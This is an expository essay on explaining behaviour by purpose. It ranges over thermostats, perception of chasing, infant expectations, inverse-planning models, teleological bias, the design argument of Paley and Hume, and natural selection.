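# Explaining purposeful-seeming behaviour by attributing a purpose to something behind it

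## What is being claimed when behaviour is explained by a purpose?

A teleological explanation accounts for something by an end that it serves. For example, bees huddle to keep warm, and a knife is sharp because knives are for cutting. The name comes from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal, and philosophers have argued over such explanations since at least Plato and Aristotle. Tugby observes in *Teleology* that many people who work in biology, psychology and similar fields still regard them as indispensable, although students often hear that Descartes and others drove them out of science in the early modern period.

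People often back up such an explanation by pointing to something that was already there. Suppose a walker finds a line of stones across a stream and concludes that somebody wanted to cross with dry feet. The reasoning has three steps:

1. There is a regularity. The stones lie in a line, at even intervals, from bank to bank.
2. The regularity looks aimed at an outcome. The stones lie as they would if something had arranged them for crossing.
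3. Something existed before the arrangement did, had that outcome as its aim, and produced the arrangement because of it.

Step 2 compares what the walker sees with what something with an aim would have produced. That comparison can be fair however the stones got there. Step 3 is a claim about how they got there, and it would be false if a flood had left them in the same arrangement.

The hunting behaviour of *Portia* spiders shows the same gap. They make detours around obstacles that look planned, because they appear to scan the terrain before setting out and they carry on towards the prey even when the detour takes it out of sight. Drawing on work by Louise Barrett, Okasha (2022) reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that experiments found the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule of thumb, based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. The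 route is still goal-directed, in the sense that it reliably tends towards one outcome from different starting points and despite disturbance. An observer who says this is right at step 2, but goes wrong at step 3 by adding that the spider worked out the route beforehand and followed it for that reason.

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that organisms and machines both operate towards ends, but that only machines justify inferring an external creator who built them to a plan. His reason is that the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another, whereas a machine needs someone outside it to assemble and repair it. On Nicholson's view, someone who judges that a heart is there for pumping blood is right, and goes wrong only by adding a designer who wanted the blood pumped. He attributes the purpose to the organism rather than dismissing it as an illusion.

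Step 2 can also be disputed. Okasha raises the possibility that the processes people call goal-directed (a tadpole's metamorphosis, a firefly's mating display, the production of immune cells) have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke in human observers. If so, saying that a process looks aimed partly describes the observer.

### The thermostat

Philosophers who write about purpose often use the thermostat as an example, because it is simple enough that nobody disagrees about how it works. A traditional thermostat senses temperature with a bimetallic strip, made of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts when they warm up, so that the strip bends. In a common household model, the strip forms a coil with an electrical contact on its free end. As the room cools, the coil turns until this contact meets a fixed one, which closes a circuit and starts the heater. As the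 room warms, the coil turns back and breaks the circuit. A small magnet holds the contacts together until the room has warmed by several degrees; without it, the heater would switch on and off continually. A lever rotates the whole coil to change the temperatures at which the heater switches on and off.

In Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a thermostat's switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70, so the room stays near 68. This is negative feedback, in which a system uses the gap between its present state and a goal state to reduce that gap, and some definitions of purpose require nothing more.

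A heated room illustrates the three steps. When somebody opens a window in January and then closes it, the temperature climbs back to where it was. This regularity looks aimed at a warm room. If there is a purpose here, it is to keep the room warm, and something must be its bearer, the thing whose purpose it is. There are four candidates.

The purpose may belong to the device itself. Tugby counts thermostats as arguably goal-directed systems, and says that the function of a thermostat's bimetallic strip is to gauge temperature. Bennett gives a psychological version: the thermostat "wants" a warmer room and "thinks" that it can get one by closing its switch, so the switch closes. The quotation marks are his, but he takes the structure seriously, and he shows what it requires by discussing a machine that lacks it, a vending machine described by the philosopher Ned Block. In its first state,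 the machine sells a Coke for a dime. If someone puts in a nickel, it moves to a second state, in which it needs only another nickel. Block called this second state a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that nothing the machine does in that state is done because it is a way to get a nickel. The thermostat at least does something that tends to bring about what it supposedly wants.

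The purpose may also belong to the maker or the user. Nicholson holds that a machine serves the interests of its maker or user and has none of its own. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, applies the same idea to how people talk about thermostats. He argues that we find it natural to say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because our tools are extensions of our purposes, but that this is a metaphor and proves nothing about the tool.

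Nicholson and Searle have no need to choose between the maker's purpose and the user's, but the two can easily differ. The manufacturer's engineers, who had never heard of this room, wanted a switch that would hold whatever temperature a customer chose. The person who pushed the lever to 68 wanted this room warm. If a landlord pushes it down to 60 to save fuel, the purpose behind the setting changes but the mechanism does not. The engineers' purpose explains why there is a switch built this way, and the user's explains why it closes at 66 rather than 58.

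Bennett concludes that this leaves nothing at all in the case of the thermostat itself. Everything it does falls under one generalization about a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, which doesn't mention 68 as a goal, or anything like a belief or desire. Where a single mechanism explains the same behaviour as an account based on wants, Bennett thinks we should accept the mechanism and reject the other account as false. His "unity condition" says that talk of wants and thoughts is legitimate only where it groups together episodes that no one mechanical generalization would group. An animal hunting for food meets the condition. It runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to various sights, smells and sounds, and in every episode it has evidence that the movement will get it food. Bennett allows that the condition is a matter of degree, with many middling cases.

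The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that Bennett's condition would deny that a creature has intentions merely because it had only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that if one kind of stimulus always sets off one kind of movement, intuition gives little support to the idea that thought guides the catching. But even if the condition is correct, it rules out only the device. The engineers and the householder did want something. "Nothing" would be the whole answer only if the thermostat had a different past, for example if a strip, a contact and a heater had fallen together in a scrapyard and nobody had ever noticed. A room with that thermostat would also stay near 68 degrees, so an observer with only a record of the temperature could not tell which of the four candidates was right.

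### Goal, purpose, function and intention

Four words have been doing different jobs here, and ordinary English lets them run together.

A goal is the state or outcome that someone says behaviour is directed towards. For the thermostat, this is a room at about 68 degrees. A purpose is a goal regarded as belonging to something and as explaining what that thing does or what it made. Speaking of a purpose therefore implies that something has the goal, which speaking only of a goal can leave open.

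A function is what a part or trait is for, which need not be a goal that anything pursues. The bimetallic strip is for gauging temperature, but it does not try to gauge it. Okasha gives the example of a stag's antlers. We can sensibly ask what they are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity. He adds that the goal of a piece of behaviour can usually be restated as the goal of the whole animal, whereas a function cannot always be restated this way. For example, the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer places, and that is also the swallow's goal in flying south.

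An intention is narrower than any of these. It is a state of mind in which an agent represents an outcome and acts to bring it about. Biologists often use the language of intention to talk about function, and Okasha warns against taking it literally. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. A biologist may say that they "want" the queen's offspring to be reared instead, and this can be a good summary of why the behaviour evolved. But it is wrong as an account of what goes on in the bee, since on Okasha's view the bee does not really want anything and its hormones drive the behaviour.

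For many behaviours, the goal and the function are the same. Saying that the function of a bird's dance is to attract mates is practically the same as saying that this is its goal. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave an example where they differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright said the goal of this movement was to keep the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter can establish this with artificial lamps. The movement's function, he said, was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

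Okasha points out that the biology is not quite right. The plankton do respond mainly to light, but maintaining the oxygen supply is unlikely to be the benefit, and the leading hypothesis is that the movement keeps them away from predators. Wright's philosophical point still holds, because the plankton track light but natural selection favoured this behaviour for its effect on something else that varies with light.

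The distinction between function and goal still survives in a reduced form. Wright thought that a function could differ from a goal in two ways, by accompanying the goal or by following from it. Okasha accepts only the first without reservation. Suppose that behaviour *b* brings about goal *g*, and *g* causes a benefit *c*. If *c* helps the animal to survive, then so does *g*, and *g* could equally be called the function. Picking one link of the chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The plankton are a clearer case because their benefit lies outside the chain. Safety from predators tends to be found in the same place as shade, but shade does not produce it in the way that eating produces nourishment. An observer who reasoned from the benefit back to an aim would conclude that the plankton were trying to avoid predators. A lamp would show the mistake, because the plankton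 would move away from its light even when this took them no further from predators.

### Why people look for something beforehand

Teleological explanations account for what happens now by citing what happens later. For example, a heater comes on at three in the morning "because" the room will then be warm by four. If that "because" is causal, a later event appears to cause an earlier one, and hardly any philosopher believes that this happens in ordinary heating systems.

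Attributing a purpose to something that existed before the behaviour avoids having to say that a later outcome caused it. The householder wanted a warm room and set the lever at ten the previous evening, and that earlier want caused what followed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel recognized this as the main attraction of tying goals to intentions, but he rejected the tie because tadpoles develop into frogs without intending to. The biologist Ernst Mayr appealed instead to an evolved program. On his account, a salmon heads for its natal stream guided by instructions that encode the endpoint and exist before the journey starts. Okasha considers the program at best a metaphor, because the action of genes depends so much on the conditions around them, and would rather appeal to an inner state that represents the goal. In all these proposals, the behaviour is caused by a present state that is about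 the outcome, so the outcome itself does not have to cause it.

Tugby thinks the worry about backward causation rests on a misunderstanding. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no future cutting to act as a cause. The same holds for Okasha's example of a salmon that is heading for its natal stream even though the stream has dried up. Tugby grants that it is hard to say what makes a thing directed at an outcome that never arrives, but that question does not involve backward causation.

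The worry about backward causation is a reason to think that some earlier state causes the behaviour, but not that this state is an aim. At three in the morning, a cold metal strip closes the switch, and no future event is involved. Every ordinary mechanism avoids backward causation, including those that Bennett thinks leave no room for wants. So step 3 needs other support.

### Three questions

Since step 3 is a hypothesis about causes, one can weigh it against its rivals as one would any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) includes a form of Bayes' rule that suits the job: the ratio of the probabilities of two hypotheses, given some evidence, equals the ratio of their probabilities before the evidence multiplied by the number of times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. In symbols, for hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence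 $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

If $H_1$ is that the thermostat wants a warm room and $H_2$ is that it is merely a switch with two thresholds, a steady 68 degrees is about equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and another month of steady temperatures would barely change the relative odds of the two hypotheses.

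An explanation by purpose can be wrong about whether there is a purpose at all, rather than a regularity that only looks aimed, about what the purpose is, or about whose it is. A thermostat's switch responds to the temperature of its own strip, so in a normal winter "keep the strip at 68" fits its behaviour as well as "keep the room at 68" does. But if somebody holds a candle under the strip, the heating shuts off even when the room is cold, which fits only the first purpose. It helps to ask about the three separately, because we can sometimes answer one without another. An archaeologist, for example, can be sure that somebody made a bronze object for a purpose and have no idea what the purpose was.

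Conversely, biologists can know what outcome a behaviour promotes without knowing what, if anything, has that outcome as a purpose. Okasha describes ants infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening an infected ant climbs to the tip of a blade of grass and clamps its jaws onto it, which makes a grazing sheep more likely to swallow the ant. The ant does the climbing and the fluke benefits, but knowing this does not settle which of them, if either, has the outcome as a purpose.

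## Why do people see purpose in regular behaviour?

Most people see a purpose straight away when they watch something move, even when it is only a cardboard shape. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle's side opened and closed like a door. They made the film by photographing cardboard cut-outs repeatedly, moving each one a short distance between exposures.

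In "An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior", 34 women watched a film of moving geometric shapes, with no instruction except to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes' movements as the actions of living beings, nearly always people (two women saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. The remaining woman wrote about triangles and rectangles until near the end, when she called the large triangle "he".

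A second group, of 36 women, were asked to treat the shapes as persons, so it means little that they did, but they agreed to a striking extent. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the "house" out of fear or for protection. Half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman.

A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories had little in common. One woman saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another saw a husband and wife arguing over a child. So viewers were ready to see people in either version, and the second group's agreement must have come from the order of the movements.

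Heider and Simmel traced much of the purpose that viewers saw in moving shapes to what the viewers thought caused each movement. When a triangle and the door moved together in their film, every viewer saw the triangle pushing or pulling the door, even when the film was played in reverse. The door never moved without another shape touching it, whereas the shapes often moved alone. Heider and Simmel also concluded that a movement's motive cannot be identified without its context. A dog running behind a rabbit is chasing it, but a small rabbit running behind a big one is following it. When the disc entered the house, most viewers said that it was hiding, and when the large triangle entered shortly afterwards, they said that it was going after the disc.

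There are two reasons to be careful with this experiment. First, people can describe a film as a story without believing it, and one participant was openly joking when writing about "Lovers in the two-dimensional world". Second, the movements did have a purpose behind them. Heider and Simmel moved every piece by hand, and their own outline of the film includes a fight and a chase. Anyone who took the film literally would have been right that someone had a purpose, but wrong to attribute it to the shapes rather than the filmmakers.

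### Which movements look like a chase

Heider and Simmel's film contains too many cues at once to show which matter. *Pursuit tracks chase*, a paper on how people's eyes move when they look for a chase, describes two ways later researchers dealt with this. Some built displays by hand and adjusted them one feature at a time. Others looked for the simplest movements that make something look alive. For example, Tremoulet and Feldman found in 2000 that a single dot can look alive if it changes speed and direction at the same moment.

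Most of these experiments asked people to rate or describe what they saw. In *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009), Gao, Newman and Scholl objected that such answers may reflect what viewers concluded rather than what they saw, so they used a task with a right answer. Several identical discs moved about a screen, and on some trials one of them, the "wolf", was programmed to pursue another, the "sheep". Viewers had to say whether there was a chase.

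The experimenters varied how directly the wolf pursued the sheep. It either headed straight for the sheep or could stray from that line by up to a set angle. People detected the chase well when the limit was no more than about 30 degrees, and did much worse as it grew. But a wolf that strays by up to 60 degrees still gets closer to its sheep over time, so people failed to see a pursuit that was present in both the program and the movements. When the shapes had a visible front, the chase was also easier to see if the wolf faced the sheep.

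In another version, participants steered the sheep and tried not to get caught. They did worst at intermediate angles, where the wolf's pursuit was direct enough to catch them but not obvious enough for them to notice in time. So people can miss real goal-directed movement as well as see it where there is none.

### Infants and efficient paths

Adults have seen thousands of chases and many cartoons, so their reactions could come from experience. Psychologists therefore turned to infants. They show an infant one event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, then change something and measure how long the infant looks. Infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations.

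In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method with a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They then took the barrier away. In one test event, the small circle made the same jump even though nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, a movement the infants had not seen it make.

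Infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, though the straight path should have surprised them more if they had learned only what the movement looked like. Other infants had first watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, so the jump was pointless from the start. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test, which shows that the difference does not come from jumping being more interesting to watch. The infants in the first group seem to have expected an efficient route to the large circle.

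*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports the same ability in nine-month-olds, and the infants in the detour experiments that Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review were six to twelve months old. Researchers agree less about what triggers the expectation. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes several theorists' proposal that infants use cues in the motion, such as a thing starting to move by itself, to identify the agents whose actions have goals. Csibra found that such cues help, but that infants can see a path as leading to a goal without knowing what set the thing moving.

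Csibra and Gergely (1998) give two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" relates the action to an outcome and to the obstacles in between. "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of mind that caused the action. They argue that infants begin with explanations of the first kind, and that children later build explanations in terms of wants and beliefs on top of these. Their claim is more careful than the title of the 1995 paper, which could suggest that infants attribute wants to circles.

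An infant who expects the efficient path has reached step 2 in the example of the walker and the stones, judging that the behaviour looks aimed at an outcome. The experiments don't show that the infant has reached step 3, inferring that something had that aim beforehand. If Csibra and Gergely are right, people can take step 2 without step 3, at least early in life.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

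Someone who knows what an efficient path to a goal looks like can also infer the goal from the path. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned this idea into a mathematical model of how people understand action. The model's central assumption, the principle of rationality, is that agents plan approximately rationally to achieve their goals, given what they believe about the world.

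The model has two parts. The forward part is a planner. Given a goal and a map of the obstacles, it works out how probable each possible movement is, with movements that bring the goal closer at low cost being more probable than wasteful ones. The planner is only approximately rational, so every movement has some probability. The inverse part takes the movements that an observer has seen and asks, for each candidate goal, how probable they would have been if the agent had had that goal. Bayes' rule then combines the answers with how plausible each goal was at the outset:

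$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal}).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The probability of each candidate goal is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total for all candidate goals.

Suppose someone is crossing a square and could be going to only two places, a bakery (A) or a bus stop (B). At first the two are equally likely. If she is going to the bakery, each step has a probability of 0.8 of taking her towards it, since people swerve around puddles and other pedestrians. If she is going to the bus stop, each step has a probability of 0.3 of taking her towards the bakery. Assume the steps are independent given her goal. An observer sees her take three steps towards the bakery.

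| Steps seen towards A | Probability of these steps if the goal is A | Probability of these steps if the goal is B | Probability that the goal is A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.027 | 0.95 |

The last figure is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027). No single step is strong evidence, but three together make the bakery about nineteen times as likely as the bus stop.

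The infant experiments fit this scheme well. If the circle is heading for the large circle, a jump is probable when there is a barrier in the way and improbable when the barrier has gone. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used an earlier version of the model to predict what an agent would do after such a change. In the 2009 paper they tested the model on adults, who watched animated agents move through simple mazes and judged where the agents were going. The judgments came close to what approximately rational inference predicts. The judgments also showed that people are flexible about what they count as a goal and allow, for example, that an agent has changed its mind on the way.

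That is good evidence that people infer goals in roughly this way when they believe they are watching an agent in a simple maze, but it is no evidence that they are right to believe this. The calculation divides all the probability among the goals, so some goal has to rank highest. The figure of 0.95 means a probability of 95 per cent, assuming that she is going to one of these two places.

Adding a third hypothesis can change the result considerably. Suppose the thing crossing the square might be a paper bag, blown by a steady wind that gives each movement a 0.8 probability of being towards the bakery. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, then after three movements towards the bakery, the probability that something is heading there as its goal is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027 + 0.512), or about 0.49, and the probability that it is a windblown bag is the same. More movements towards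 the bakery would make the bus stop hypothesis negligible, but the other two would remain equally probable.

If the alternative had instead been that the bag was drifting at random, with a probability of 0.5 of moving towards the bakery each time, the three movements would have favoured the goal by about four to one. An observer can therefore learn from movements whether there is a goal, but only by comparing that explanation with a specific alternative. Baker and colleagues tested a version of their framework that assumes the thing observed is an intentional agent, but they suggest that researchers could extend it to infer whether something is one.

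### Do people perceive purpose or infer it?

The word "inverse" makes it sound as if people do a calculation, but nobody watching a chase is aware of doing one. This has led to a dispute about whether people see purpose, as they see colour and movement, or infer it from what they see.

Several findings favour the view that people perceive purpose rather than infer it. The impression comes quickly and persists even when viewers know that the shapes are cardboard. It also depends on specific details of the display. In Gao, Newman and Scholl's experiments, people knew they were looking for a "wolf", a disc that was chasing another, but missed it when it strayed too far from a direct path to its target. They could have identified it by measuring the discs' movements. A conclusion reached by reasoning would not depend so closely on the angle of a disc's path.

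Other findings suggest that people infer motives rather than see them directly. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film interpreted the same movement into the house as hiding or pursuit depending on what happened before and afterwards. The effect of later events is hard to explain if the motive is visible in the movement itself. Visual search provides further evidence. Some features, such as a red dot among green ones, "pop out", so that people find them just as quickly however many other things are on the screen. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports that a chase does not pop out. People had to search for it with effort, and each extra object slowed them down twice as much as when they were looking for objects of identical colour.

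The search result shows only that detecting a chase takes attention, which is compatible with either view. A chase is a relation between two objects, and the viewer has to attend to both to see it. Many things that people undoubtedly see also do not pop out, such as a letter T among many letter Ls.

Heider and Simmel call their subject "perception", but they explain in a footnote that they use the word for all the cognitive processes that follow a stimulus. Their wording therefore doesn't settle whether people attribute purpose through visual perception or conscious reasoning. The inverse-planning model also leaves this open, because it describes only which conclusions people reach from which evidence, and the visual system could reach those conclusions without conscious reasoning.

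The evidence best fits a mixed answer, in which people perceive some purposes and infer others. They may see that one disc is chasing another, and infer that it is doing so out of jealousy. The difference affects how easily people can correct a mistake. They should drop a false conclusion once they have better evidence, but a false appearance may remain, just as a stick half in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. Even if an impression of purpose is called perception, its reliability depends on how often it occurs when there is no purpose.

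### Purposes in nature and in accidents

People also see purpose in things that don't move like agents. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, asked undergraduates to judge whether statements were good explanations of natural phenomena. Some statements gave scientifically unwarranted purposes, for example that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. Others gave false physical explanations, such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". Students who had to answer quickly accepted more of the unwarranted purposes than students who could take their time. They did not make more mistakes about the physical explanations, so carelessness alone does not explain the difference.

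Trained scientists show this tendency too. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, gave a similar test to physical scientists at leading American universities. The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purposes overall than undergraduates or other people their age, but they too accepted more under time pressure. In a second study, they did no better than humanities scholars. Long education seems to reduce the tendency, but scientific training in particular does not seem to reduce it further.

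Kelemen and colleagues take this to show that explaining by purpose is a default that people learn to suppress. The results support something like a default, but the wording of the statements allows another explanation. Both halves of "The sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" are true, so a hurried reader who skips the "because" will accept the sentence without having any view about what the sun is for. Accepting it also falls short of step 3, since it doesn't involve attributing the purpose to anyone or anything.

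Rosset's own experiments concern human actions, where the actor clearly can have a purpose and the only question is whether they intended the outcome. *It's no accident* (Rosset, 2008) reports three studies testing whether people treat all actions as intentional by default. In the first, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe either a deliberate act or an accident, and chose between the two. Those who had to answer fast chose "on purpose" significantly more often. In the second, participants described the same actions in their own words and mostly treated them as intentional, even those that are typically accidents, such as breaking a vase.

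The third study used memory as a sign of mental effort. One group judged whether each of 12 sentences described something intentional, and another judged whether it was pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the sentences about unintentional actions than the second did. Rosset argues that people had to work to override an initial reading of these actions as intentional, and that this effort made the sentences more memorable.

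In *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, Hughes and Sandry (2012) did not find the effect of time pressure. Their participants were no more likely to call an ambiguous action intentional when they had to hurry. They also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones. If people had to override a first impression of intention to recognize an accident, they should have responded to accidents more slowly.

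Eisenkoeck's (2019) thesis on the bias describes Rosset's proposal as a model with two processes, an automatic one that treats every action as intentional and a slower, controlled one that can overrule it. If the model is right, keeping the slower process busy should lead people to judge more actions intentional. Researchers have tested this by having people memorize digits while they watch clips of a finger and a key moving down together, where either the finger could be pressing the key or the key could be pulling the finger. People call the movement intentional a little over 60 per cent of the time, although the key pulls the finger in every clip. This supports a mild bias towards seeing intention. But memorizing more digits makes no reliable difference, which counts against the proposed mechanism.

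Wording also affects judgements of intention. Under time pressure, people tend to call the grammatical subject of a sentence intentional and the person named as its object unintentional. The person is the subject in "He set the house on fire", so some of Rosset's effect may come from English sentence structure.

### An over-sensitive detector of agents

These findings often appear together as evidence for a single evolutionary hypothesis. In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that people see agents everywhere because missing a real one is more dangerous than imagining one. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses very little, but the opposite mistake can be fatal. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that humans have a "hyperactive agent detection device", a mental mechanism that natural selection has made prone to false alarms, and used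 it to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

Suppose that running away takes 1 unit of effort and that staying put when there is a bear does harm equal to 200 units. Then running is worthwhile whenever the probability of a bear is above 1 in 200. This argument is sound, but it only shows when to run. The hiker can run while thinking that there is probably no bear, and the difference in harm gives her no reason to think otherwise. Natural selection might have produced jumpy people with accurate beliefs. To explain why people believe in agents too often, the argument needs a further premise, for example that people form a belief first and act only on that.

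Infants in their first year prefer watching a chase to watching shapes that move like billiard balls, which suggests that sensitivity to agents starts early. Showing that people are over-sensitive to agents would require an experiment that counts false alarms. Heider and Simmel's film cannot be used for this because its makers moved the shapes in ways that resembled a fight. Gao, Newman and Scholl used a task in which people could be wrong, but one of their main findings was about pursuers that people overlooked.

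Direct tests have not supported the hypothesis. If the mechanism evolved as protection against predators, danger should make it more active. In a series of experiments published in 2019, Maij, van Schie and van Elk exposed people to various threats and measured how readily they detected agents in ambiguous displays. On the whole, threat made no difference. Pictures and sounds in a laboratory are a poor substitute for a real predator, but even if that explains the result, the hypothesis still lacks the support it was supposed to have.

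Expectation does affect how often people detect beings that aren't there. In another 2019 experiment, Andersen and colleagues had people look for beings in a virtual forest. Participants who expected an encounter to be likely made many more false detections than those who expected it to be unlikely. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but much less. This fits the Bayesian account, which needs no special device for detecting agents. Someone who thinks agents are common needs less evidence to conclude that she has met one, and most people have good reason to think they are common because they grew up among other people. Belief in spirits could therefore produce false alarms, whereas in Barrett's explanation false alarms help produce the belief.

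The evolutionary hypothesis also groups judgements that may have separate causes. Seeing a disc as a pursuer involves identifying it as an agent. Calling a fire deliberate involves judging the intention of someone already known to exist. Agreeing that the sun shines for the sake of life requires no agent. A person could be prone to any one of these without the others. There is fair evidence that people lean towards purpose in each case, at least under some conditions, but much less evidence that a single evolved detector is responsible.

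Okasha raises the suggestion that people project goals onto nature. If people do see purpose too readily, their impression of a purpose is weaker evidence that there is one, but it doesn't follow that the purpose is probably an illusion. If a pattern strikes people as purposeful in 90 per cent of the cases in which there is a purpose and in 10 per cent of those in which there is none, the impression multiplies the odds of a purpose by nine. Someone who began at even odds should then end up 90 per cent confident. If a bias raises the second figure to 60 per cent, the impression multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same person should end up 60 per cent confident.

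Even then, the impression counts slightly in favour of a purpose. It would count against one only if people had it more often when there was no purpose than when there was, and no experiment on these biases has found that. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is a poor guide to fires, but its ringing doesn't show that the house is safe, so it is still sensible to check the kitchen.

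## When is it reasonable to infer a purposeful cause behind a pattern?

The design argument is the inference of this kind that philosophers have studied most closely. It starts from the order in nature, usually in plants and animals, and concludes that an intelligent being produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* divides such arguments into three parts: the world has some observable property, that property is good evidence of design, and therefore a designer is the best explanation. Most of the dispute is over the second part, and the same question arises for any pattern that looks purposeful.

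In *Natural Theology* (1802), William Paley imagined finding a stone on a heath, and then a watch. If asked how the stone got there, he could answer that it might always have been there. He could not say this of the watch, because its parts fit together to move the hands at a regular rate, and it would not tell the time if they had a different shape, size or order. The wheels are made of brass, which does not rust, and the only glass is over the face, where the hands need to be visible. Paley concluded that the watch must have had a maker who understood its construction and intended its use.

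Hunt (2023), in *Why is the Teleological Argument so Popular?*, reads Paley's argument as an inference to the best explanation from three properties: a complex arrangement of parts, a benefit it yields, and the close dependence of that benefit on the arrangement. Paley thought the works of nature have these properties, as artefacts do, and compared the eye with a telescope. A fish's lens is much rounder than a land animal's, as it must be to focus light entering the eye from water. Paley denied that the argument is weakened if nobody has ever seen a maker at work, if the mechanism sometimes goes wrong, or if some of its parts have no known use.

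### Hume's objections

David Hume had already attacked the argument in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779. Cleanthes, who defends the argument in the book, compares nature to a great machine made up of smaller ones. He reasons that similar effects have similar causes, so the cause of nature must be something like the human minds that design machines.

The sceptic Philo replies that such reasoning is only as strong as the resemblance between the cases. Someone who has found that blood circulates in some people can be sure that it circulates in the next person. Finding it only in frogs and fish gives a strong presumption, but not certainty, that it circulates in people too. People who reasoned from animals that sap circulates in plants turned out to be wrong. A house is proof of a builder because we have experience of builders producing houses, but nobody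 has any experience of the origin of worlds.

Cleanthes answers that the same objection would rule out Copernicus's theory, since nobody has seen other earths move. Philo replies that the Moon and Venus are other earths, and we can watch them go round. That reply works, but his demand for other cases to compare is too strict in general. Cosmologists have learned a good deal about the early universe from the traces it left, without a second universe for comparison. The demand is also a weaker objection to Paley's argument from eyes, because there are many eyes to compare.

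Philo's other suggestion has held up better. Hume has him point out that reason is only one known source of order. A tree passes its order on to the tree that grows from its seed, without knowing it. Philo says the world looks more like an animal or a vegetable than a watch, so if we judge its origin by resemblance, perhaps it grew from a seed in the form of a comet. A third character, Demea, protests that Philo has no data for this. Philo agrees, and says nobody has data for any theory of how the world began. He adds that on a planet of spiders, it would seem obvious that a spider had spun the world from its belly.

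Demea also objects that a power to pass on order must itself come from design. Philo calls this begging the question. Paley takes Demea's view and supports it with the good example of a watch that contains tools for making other watches. Whoever found it would learn that an earlier watch had probably produced this one, but would only admire the original maker more. Paley compares the earlier watch to a stream that grinds corn, since nobody would conclude that the stream built the mill. He adds that tracing the watches back for ever would not help either, because each one shows as much contrivance as the next, and an infinitely long chain can no more hold itself up than a short one.

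Hume's Philo also argues that if order needs a cause, so does the order among the ideas in the designer's mind. If we may leave that order unexplained, he says, we could just as well leave the order of the material world unexplained. Cleanthes replies that a cause can explain an event even if we cannot explain the cause. He is right about ordinary cases, since an archaeologist who finds a pot can infer that someone made it without explaining how people came to exist.

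Philo replies that scientists explain particular effects by more general causes, which can be worth having even if they remain unexplained. Cleanthes instead explains one particular thing by another that needs explaining just as much. Potters account for a great many pots, and we know about them from other evidence, whereas Cleanthes knows of the designing mind only from the world he uses it to explain. So the regress is a problem for a cause like that mind, but not for a potter.

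### What natural selection changed

Paley allowed one exception to his argument about the chain of watches. If the difficulty of explaining their design shrank a little with each step back, he wrote, going back far enough might eliminate it. He saw no such tendency in a line of watches that copy themselves, and he was right about exact copies.

If watches could make slightly different copies of themselves, and those that kept better time left more copies, later watches would tend to keep better time than earlier ones. Tracing the line back would lead to simpler and simpler mechanisms. This is roughly the theory Charles Darwin published in 1859. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variations, and the variations that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common.

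Random variations are far more likely to produce adaptation when the good ones are kept, so people badly misstate the odds when they describe this, as they sometimes do, as explaining adaptation by chance. Suppose a lock has ten wheels with ten positions each. Someone who spins all the wheels at random has one chance in ten billion of opening it. If each wheel clicks and stays put once it is right, she needs about ten tries per wheel, or a hundred in all.

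The comparison depends on the lock clicking at each correct wheel. An ordinary lock gives no reward for nine correct wheels, and natural selection likewise cannot favour half an eye unless it is of some use. Critics of Darwin have often raised this objection. There is a good answer for eyes, because living animals benefit from eyes at many stages of complexity. Some have light-sensitive patches, some have cups that show roughly where light is coming from, some, such as the nautilus, have pinhole eyes without a lens, and others have eyes with a lens.

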